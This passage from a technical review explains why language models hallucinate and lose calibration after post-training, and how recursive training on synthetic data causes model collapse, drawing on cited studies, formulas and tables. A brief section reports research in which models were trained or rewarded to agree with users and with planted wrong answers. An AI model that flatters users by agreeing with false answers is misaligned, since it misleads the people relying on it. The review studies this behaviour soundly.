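The proof adds the share of errors the model accepts to the share of true text it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/E, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the total probability it gives those errors. The share of true text it rejects is within δ of the total probability it gives to rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most V/E of that probability, and rejected errors account for the rest. Twice the misjudgement rate is the sum of the two shares, so it can't exceed the model's error rate plus V/E plus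 δ.

A model can't avoid misjudging some facts, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The number of people whose birthday appears only once in the data indicates how many birthdays are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

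That figure is approximate, because the full bound also subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate the bound guarantees is about 8% with a million statements and 18% with 100 million.

A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the training text, in which people state birthdays. Pre-training rewards matching that text, so it rewards calibrated probabilities for whole statements, but it doesn't ensure that the model expresses doubt. A model can give all 365 dates the same probability, pick one at random and state it as fact.

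The proof assumes that all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise the error rate, but do not derive by how much. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not define truth independently of the training documents. It counted any statement that could appear in them as a fact, including common myths.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but many benchmarks discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

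"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and giving 1 point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know".

In a small experiment, Kang and colleagues had already found that such incentives work. Their reinforcement learning gave a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but increasingly declined when doing so earned 0.

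### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early example of how post-training can affect calibration. Its curves, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the same change in six open models. The table compares each base model with its chat version on MMLU. The expected calibration error uses the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

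| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, chat (%) | Calibration error, base (points) | Calibration error, chat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

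Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, and 13.1 points of that increase remained when the researchers tested the chat models without the usual conversational format, so most of it came from the training itself.

Several features of post-training could make models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the models used to score answers often rate confident answers higher, whether they are right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to training that encourages models to agree with users. Neither cause requires false facts in the training data.

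Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points without retraining. However, the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced this error.

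Other repairs train models to state their confidence more accurately. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently GPT-4.1-mini answered each question. Models can be consistently wrong, so the researchers trained it to report the accuracy they had observed at each level of consistency. Calibration error was 27 points lower than when they trained it to report consistency directly, but the model got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

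Reasoning models need examples of their own mistakes to learn when to be unsure, but imitating those mistakes could harm their reasoning. To avoid this, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models on the confidence stated in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

Long answers are harder to calibrate because each one contains many claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that rewarding whole answers for good calibration gives a weak training signal, because differences in content outweigh differences in calibration. Its method instead trains the model to prefer a version of its own answer with corrected confidence in each claim.

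### The missing test of false facts

No published experiment seems to train one model on false facts and a copy on matched true facts, then compare their calibration on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately avoided false facts. Giving Barack Obama a false birthplace, for example, would probably change something the model already knew instead of adding something new.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to testing how training on false facts affects calibration. The study used reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on MMLU. Calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the result is not evidence of the collapse named in the title. It is also weak evidence that false beliefs are harmless, since a model can learn to agree with a wrong answer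 without believing it.

Sutradhar and Roger's measurements of reality drift are more suggestive. Training on documents about a single false claim made their models greatly overestimate the probability that unfamiliar, invented things were real. But they had no matched documents about true claims for comparison, so we can't attribute the effect to the claim being false.

A standard calibration test could easily miss the effect of one implanted falsehood. If a model assigns a claim a probability of 5% when the evidence supports 90%, its confidence is off by 85 percentage points. But if that claim is one of 1,000 test questions, it adds at most 0.085 percentage points to the overall calibration error. A useful test would need many questions about the consequences of the false claim and about unfamiliar things in the same subject, where confidence is most likely to change.

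## How repeated training on model output loses information

In the experiments described so far, false documents, wrong answers and junk posts entered a model's training only once. When models write some of the text that later models learn from, errors can build up from one generation to the next, and later models can lose information.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe the process as a loop. Developers train model 0 on human data. Model 0 generates a dataset, model 1 learns from that dataset and generates another, and so on. More generally, the data for each new generation can be a mixture:

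p_next = α p_model + β p_previous + γ p_original

A share α of the data comes from the newest model, β from the dataset that model learned from, and γ from the original human source, and the three shares add up to 1. The paper's mathematical results assume α = 1, so each model learns only from the previous model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting loss of information model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, such as uncommon words, facts and styles. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that the training data drift further from the original with each generation. Model collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one, and from the sudden breakdown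 that Yang and colleagues saw after single edits to a model's weights.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues identify three kinds of error that repeated training on model output can compound. Statistical error arises because every dataset is finite, so it represents some things too often and others too rarely or not at all. This error would disappear with unlimited samples.

Expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data accurately, however much data it is trained on. Suppose the original numbers form two separate clusters and the model is a single bell curve. It will generate many numbers in the gap between the clusters, where there were none. By itself, this error occurs only once, because the next model trains on output from a single bell curve, which it can fit perfectly.

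Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Different kinds of error can also interact. For example, a more flexible network can represent the data better, but it can also fit random quirks of a particular sample and pass them on to the next model.

### A bell curve that narrows

In the simplest case, the model can represent the data exactly and training is perfect, so the only source of error is the finite sample. Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². We draw M numbers and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance s² is the average squared distance from x̄. We then draw M numbers from the fitted curve,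 fit again, and repeat.

In any sample, the average squared distance from the true mean is s² + (x̄ − μ)². Over many samples this total averages σ², and the part (x̄ − μ)² averages σ²/M. Therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/M = σ²(1 − 1/M)

The points in a sample lie slightly closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean, so the variance measured around the sample mean is slightly too low. This repeats in every generation, so after n generations the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/M)ⁿ, where σ² is the original variance and M is the number of samples drawn per generation. With M = 100 and n = 100, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

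Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. With M = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. With maximum likelihood, which divides by M, a typical run has about 13% left. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimation also worsens the decline in more complex generative models.

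Meanwhile, the fitted mean drifts because nothing corrects it back toward μ. It ends up about as far from μ as a single draw from the original data would be. Eventually the model generates the same number over and over, and that number probably differs from μ.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before sampling error causes collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples in each generation. With a million samples per generation, 99.99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. If collapse appears within ten generations of training on a large dataset, something other than this kind of sampling error is probably responsible.

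### Rare items disappear

Sampling can also remove an outcome completely. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls, so it can never land on 2 again. In ten rolls, the chance of missing a particular face is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, and the chance of missing at least one face is 73%.

An item with a probability of 0.001, such as an uncommon word, has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of being missing from 1,000 draws. A model that estimates probabilities by counting gives a missing item a probability of zero, so no later generation can produce it. An item that survives has a similar risk of disappearing in the next round. There is about an 84% chance that an item starting at 0.001 will disappear within ten rounds of 1,000 draws.

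If the loop continues long enough, only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability.

Common items last much longer. According to Suresh and colleagues, an item that appeared λ times in the original data has a probability of at least about 1 − exp(−λ/k) of still being present after k rounds. For an item that appeared 100 times, that is at least about 63% after 100 rounds. Ordinary words therefore survive for many rounds, but some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, may appear only once even in a huge collection of text.

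Unlike the counting model, a neural network gives some probability to things absent from its training data, and most experiments on language models start from a network already trained on human text. The network can therefore lose information more slowly or less permanently.

The counting model also shows why collapse can happen even when all the training data is true. If the original dataset is a list of true sentences, the model only generates copies of them, so its output stays true but covers fewer facts with each round of training.

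False statements enter through the other two kinds of error. For example, Kalai and colleagues showed that even a well-calibrated model trained only on true text gets some birthdays wrong. The next model would train on both the wrong dates and the right ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

### Sampling that favours likely text

Both calculations assume that the model generates items exactly as often as its probabilities imply. But developers often adjust the sampling to favour likely text, because it tends to read better.

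Temperature, τ, is a common setting that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a sentence can end with a common word with 95% probability or a rare word with 5% probability. At τ = 0.8, the generated text contains the rare word about 2.5% of the time. Even if each later model trains on unlimited samples and learns the word's frequency perfectly, using the same temperature each time reduces the share to 1.0% in the second generation, 0.3% in the third and 0.01% in the fifth.

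Top-p sampling can remove rare words faster. It keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. In this example, the common word reaches the total by itself, so the rare word disappears at once.

### Lost tails and scaling laws

Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the amount of training data grows. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how these laws change when the data lack rare items.

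Their simplest model learns many separate facts whose frequencies follow a power law. The probability of the fact at rank i is proportional to i^(−β), so a larger β makes rare facts rarer. The model answers correctly only if a fact appeared in its training data. With T examples of real data, its error is roughly proportional to T^(−(1 − 1/β)). For β = 1.5, this is T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

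If a generator produces only the k most common facts, the error of a model trained on its output is, up to constant factors,

E ≈ T^(−(β − 1)/β) + k^(−(β − 1))

The term with k doesn't depend on T, so extra synthetic data can't reduce it. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, about 2.4% of real questions concern facts that never appear in the generator's output, and more data from the same generator helps very little beyond roughly 32,000 examples.

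A generator loses its tail even when nobody cuts it deliberately, because its own training data were finite. After T₀ examples it covers facts up to about rank T₀^(1/β), or 10,000 for a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues estimate that this loss adds an error proportional to the number of generations n, of about nT₀^(−(1 − 1/β)).

Low temperature thins the tail without removing it, because it changes the exponent from β to β/τ. At τ = 0.75, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 2. Error then falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much synthetic data rather than eight times.

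To test the theory on a real language model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage, had it write the next 32 with a temperature and top-p of 0.9, and trained the next generation on those 32. A model trained on the first generation's text still improved with more data, but less than one trained on the original passages. Text from the following generation was much less useful. The tests measured how well a model predicted real text, a combined measure of its knowledge of facts, style and grammar.

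### The OPT-125M experiment

The best-known experiment with language models, by Shumailov and colleagues, used OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on that collection from 115 to 34. The researchers then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

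They ran the loop in two ways, five times each. With no original data after the first generation, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. But they also trained these models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so keeping the original data may not explain the whole difference.

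Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, which is what losing the tails of the distribution would cause. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated. For example, the fifth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a long list of languages, and the ninth continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Even before any training on synthetic text, the model had dated one church to both the 18th century and the late 19th, so some of the errors came from the small starting model.

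The researchers generated text with beam search, which also makes the cause hard to isolate. Beam search follows several probable continuations at once, here five, and picks the most probable one overall, so it strongly favours likely text and often repeats phrases. Adding a penalty for repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled. The experiment tested only one small model and one unusually narrow way of generating text, and it did not measure reasoning.

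### Image models

Researchers at Rice University studied three versions of the same loop with image generators. One used only synthetic images, one added a fixed set of real images, and one added new real images in each generation (Rice University, *Breaking MAD*). *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) concludes that without enough new real data, either the quality or the diversity of the images falls progressively. The researchers called this Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

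In this work, quality means how realistic individual images are, and diversity means how much of the range of real images they cover. Choosing only the best-looking outputs for training kept quality high for more generations, but diversity fell faster, according to SciTechDaily. Sampling text at a low temperature has a similar effect. Someone who inspects only a few good examples can therefore miss the loss of diversity.

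Even counting the outputs in each category can fail to reveal the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on real pictures of clothing and accessories mixed with synthetic ones, some of them slightly distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of images showing the most typical kind of bag had fallen to 57% of what it should have been.

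### When facts fail before fluency

Poor text predictions and a lack of variety do not directly show whether a language model has forgotten facts. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025) tested factual knowledge with 500 MMLU questions on geography, history, religion and general facts. Keisha, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a chat model with a billion weights, for more than ten generations on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic.

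In all three runs, accuracy fell while the model still gave well-formed answers. The decline began early when all the training text was synthetic, later when half of it was, and later still when a quarter was. The model trained only on synthetic text went on to produce gibberish, and its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

The model in the half-synthetic run also became confident in wrong answers. One question was about what an alliance between two groups in ancient India had opposed. The original model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 77%. After one generation of training, the model gave the right answer with a probability of 95%, but by the eleventh generation it gave a different wrong answer with a probability of 98%. One question is weak evidence, and the researchers did not calculate calibration error, but changes like this would increase it.

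The format of the questions affected how quickly accuracy fell. In a test on US history, with training data that was half synthetic, the model did worst when the prompt included worked examples, and its accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation. With prompts that asked for a short answer, accuracy stayed above chance until about the eighth. Some of the measured loss of knowledge could be a loss of the ability to follow instructions, because a model may retain the information but fail to answer in the required format.

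None of the three mixtures consisted only of real text. Nutter and colleagues found that training a finished chat model on raw documents can lower its capability whatever the documents are about, which may explain some of the decline here. Comparing the mixtures is more informative, since the decline came earlier with more synthetic text. When the researchers used only passages related to world religions, the model's accuracy on that subject fell more slowly, by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points for general text.

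### A billion tokens per round

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran the loop with larger models and much more text. They used the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, before post-training. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It generated each passage either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

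The table gives results after the third round, and the average covers six tests. Two of these are Natural Questions, which mainly tests factual recall, and DROP, which tests reasoning about details in a passage.

| Start of each synthetic passage | 7B: average | 7B: Natural Questions | 7B: DROP | 13B: average | 13B: Natural Questions | 13B: DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no synthetic text | 59.9 | 29.0 | 40.7 | 65.3 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
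| Nothing | 58.6 | 26.0 | 38.9 | 63.6 | 33.0 | 46.9 |
| 3 real tokens | 58.4 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 63.1 | 32.9 | 46.6 |
| 64 real tokens | 59.0 | 27.8 | 39.3 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 48.2 |

Average scores fell in every condition, but by only one or two points. By the third round, perplexity on the original training data had also risen in all six runs, although it had fallen in the first round of one 13B run. These models were far from late collapse, but training on their own text had not improved them.

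Filtering by perplexity didn't help either. The researchers generated three times as much text as they needed and kept the third that was most predictable to the model, least predictable or in between. They tested this for one round on the 7B model. Keeping the middle third left the average at 59.9, the same as before training, and the other two filters lowered it slightly. All three filters gave worse perplexity on the original data.

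This study includes the control that Keisha and colleagues lacked, which was further training on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's normal training. With this text, the 7B model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, whereas it fell to 64.5 after one round of synthetic text. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain the decline.

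Loss of diversity doesn't clearly explain the test scores either. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the generated passages were, and found no consistent relationship between this measure and test scores. However, the measure covers whole passages, so it might not detect the loss of rare facts. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, usually rated the synthetic text as worse training material than the original, and did so more often in later rounds.

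### Repetition caused by the sampler

Some of the fastest losses of variety may come from a programming choice. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied self-training with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A researcher who wants reproducible results can set a seed, which fixes these random numbers.

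If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers. A token that gets a favourable number at the tenth position, for instance, will tend to appear there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same favourable number and becomes still more common.

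Liu and Han measured variety by the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every text in every generation used the same seed. It ended at 0.95 when the texts within each generation shared a seed that changed between generations, and stayed at 0.999 when every text had its own seed. Six other models also lost variety quickly with the repeated seed but not with separate seeds.

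The models still changed when the researchers used separate seeds. Five of the eight drifted slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. The other three began producing unreadable text within three generations. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, wrote long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts. They were all different, so the model scored almost perfectly on variety even though its output had become useless.

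It is unclear how many earlier results this problem affects. Liu and Han found the same seed pattern in one published study, where three-quarters of the texts in one dataset appeared between 54 and 60 times each. They did not estimate how much this affected the study's conclusions. The problem probably doesn't explain the OPT-125M results, because those came from beam search, which normally uses no random numbers. The effect disappeared when Liu and Han lowered the temperature to 0.7.

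### Does reasoning get worse?

Most of these experiments measured variety, fit to real text or factual accuracy, and few tested reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence on reasoning. The 13B model's scores fell by 1.4 to 3.0 points on DROP, which tests reasoning, and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on Natural Questions, which tests recall, so reasoning did not decline much more than recall.

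Dohmatob and colleagues tested a narrower skill by training a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model learned the task in bursts, each adding a group of divisors it could recognise. When they trained new models only on its output, the new models failed to learn some of the groups that models trained on correct answers had learned. Large divisors are rare (only about one random pair of numbers in 1,500 has a greatest common divisor of 30), so losing rare examples can mean losing part of a skill. But the output also contained the first model's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing examples and how much from false ones.

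Programming gives a broader test, because a computer can check whether the code works. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained code-writing models from four families on programs the models had written themselves. Every version of the training, including those that filtered the programs first, made the models worse on two standard sets of programming problems. The researchers suggest that later models copy the bugs and missing steps in earlier models' code.

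Decline isn't always steady. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, the extent to which the meaning of an expression follows regularly from its parts, rose at first and then fell. Repeated copying may favour regular patterns, which are easier to learn, before it starts to remove distinctions necessary to the language. Researchers who stopped an experiment after a few generations could mistake the early rise for an improvement.

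## When training on synthetic data does not cause collapse

In many of the experiments where models lost information, each new model trained only on text from the model before it. Outside these experiments, training collections usually grow, because old books and web pages remain available when synthetic text appears. Researchers therefore distinguish replacement, in which each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, from accumulation, in which the synthetic data is added to it.

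### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The original data come from a true set of weights plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Error here means the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the true weights. For the first model it is

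E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, each model's weights are the previous model's weights plus a new estimation error. These errors are independent, so their average squared sizes add up, and the average squared error after n generations is nE₁, where E₁ is the error after one generation.

Under accumulation, generation i learns from i batches of equal size. The first i − 1 batches together give the previous model's weights, wᵢ₋₁. The new batch alone would give wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is its estimation error. Averaging over all the batches gives

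wᵢ = [(i − 1)wᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ] / i = wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ/i

Dividing eᵢ by i divides its squared size by i², so the error after n generations is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations are trained. After ten generations, the error is 1.55 times the first model's, compared with 10 times under replacement.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third regime, in which the dataset grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. Error then grows slowly but without limit, roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

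| Generation | Replacement | Growing, entirely synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. None is below 1, so in this setting synthetic data never helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about estimating an average. If no new real data arrives, using only the first real batch gives a better estimate than pooling all the data.

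Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data was therefore synthetic. Each generation was a new model trained from scratch. Loss on the original kind of story rose under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. By the third generation, a model trained under replacement wrote about a mother who explains that "if you're not sure, the lumber is special", while one trained under accumulation wrote a sensible story about a crab looking for a shell. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing set of synthetic ones, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

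Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image generator. When generated faces replaced the training photographs, the generator eventually produced nearly the same face every time. Under accumulation, it still produced both men and women but stopped adding details such as glasses, and its error kept rising slowly. Keeping the old data can therefore prevent a breakdown without preserving all the rarer features.

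### A fixed training budget

Training on all the data takes more compute each generation if the dataset keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the dataset grows but each model can train only on a fixed-size sample of it. They compared this with replacing the old data each generation and with training on all the accumulated data, in three tasks: fitting Gaussians, estimating the shape of a distribution without assuming a formula for it, and fine-tuning language models.

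Replacement led to collapse in every task. With full accumulation, the models remained stable even though the real share of the data approached zero. With fixed-size samples of the accumulated data, they got worse gradually. As synthetic text accumulates, a fixed-size sample contains fewer real examples, whereas under full accumulation every model still trains on all of them.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that this third regime is the closest to what developers do, since they reuse some old data, add new web text and have limited computing power. If so, the bound of π²/6 doesn't apply directly to commercial models.

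### One result, two verdicts

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same kind of linear model. They asked whether a model trained on a mixture keeps improving as the dataset grows. For n examples in total, of which a share p is synthetic, the error is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared gap between the answers that the synthetic source gives and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c².

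Suppose there are 100 inputs and the noise variance and c² are both 1. With a million examples, all real, the error is 0.0001. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the error is about 0.01, a hundred times as large, and collecting more of the same mixture barely reduces it. If 1% are synthetic, the lower limit on the error is 0.0001, which becomes noticeable only as the dataset approaches a million examples. The paper gives 1% as an example of a harmful share and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1%, but neither is a threshold. Any fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error above some limit, and how much this matters depends on the quality of the synthetic data and the size of the dataset.

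Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so their formula would apply equally to text by human writers who all make the same mistake. The limit comes from answers that are wrong in the same direction. Random noise in the answers belongs to the first term and averages out. Similarly, random slips averaged out in Krestnikov's experiments, but a consistent false rule did not.

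The experiments only partly support the theory. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, progress slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed progress. The researchers expected progress to stop there too, but did not observe it. Larger models did better than smaller ones when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens of purely synthetic stories, but worse when trained on more than 30 billion.

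Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers often disagree because they mean different things by "collapse". They found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any rise in error compared with training on real data alone as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, or variety to shrink towards zero. Still others refer to the loss of rare items, outputs unlike anything in the real data, or a smaller benefit from additional data.

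Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was evidence against collapse because the rise had stopped. The OPT-125M experiment is just as ambiguous, because in an early version of that study perplexity settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The model therefore never collapsed under the definition that requires unlimited growth.

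The regression example shows how the optimistic and pessimistic results can both be true. After ten generations of accumulation, the error is 1.55 times the first model's and will never exceed about 1.64 times, so the model has avoided collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition. But the dataset is ten times as large, and ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of the first model's. The nine synthetic batches did not reduce the error, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by strong collapse.

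Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the accumulation papers, conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially that all earlier data is deleted. They still consider the loss of rare items a real threat. When deciding whether to add synthetic text, it is usually more useful for a developer to compare the results with what the same effort would have achieved on real text.

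### How much new real data is enough?

The bounds for accumulation assume that no real data arrives after the first batch. In practice, people continue to write, and three recent papers calculate how much of their writing a model needs. Two assume that developers discard the old data at each generation, and the third assumes that they keep it. Below, r is the share of real data in each new batch.

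Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a simplified language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. Each generation trains only on a new batch, a mixture of real text and the previous model's output, without knowing which is which. If every batch contains n examples, the error settles at

R = R₀ / [1 − (1 − r)²(n − 1)/n]

where R₀ is the error of the first model, which trained only on real text. For large n, this is 1.3 times R₀ when half of each batch is real, 5.3 times when a tenth is, and 50 times when a hundredth is. With no real data it is n times R₀, the error of a model that always produces the same word.

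The model can improve on its first version only if the batches grow. If they grow without limit, the error goes to zero for any fixed share of real text. The share can even shrink towards zero, for instance as 1/t in round t, if the batches grow as t². In that case, the number of real examples per round still rises in proportion to t.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) suggests that far less real data may be enough to prevent collapse. It studies exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes coin flips and Poisson counts, and assumes that each generation discards the earlier data. Without real data, the models drift until they produce only a few outcomes. In several examples, adding a single real data point prevented this, however many synthetic points accompanied it. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reports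 that the finding appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, and quotes Roudi as saying that computer scientists "will have the tools to prevent this potentially disastrous scenario".

The news report could give the impression that one data point in total is enough, but the calculation adds one in every round. Avoiding collapse in this sense also doesn't make the model accurate. When the synthetic batches are large, the long-run probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

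exp[−2m D(θ)]

where m is the number of real points per round and D(θ) measures how far the model is from the real source (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a fair coin with one real flip per round, this formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The model doesn't get stuck on heads or tails, but at any given time it could believe almost anything about the coin. With 50 real flips per round, it would typically be within about five percentage points of the truth. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters, can prevent collapse in some models without any real data.

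Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, assume accumulation instead. They fit a Gaussian to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples, again without labels to tell them apart. They prove that the estimates approach the true values exactly when the sum

Σ rₜ bₜ / Nₜ₊₁

grows without limit. Here rₜ is the real share of the batch that arrives in round t, bₜ is the size of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after it arrives. Each term is therefore the fraction of the whole pool that consists of new real data.

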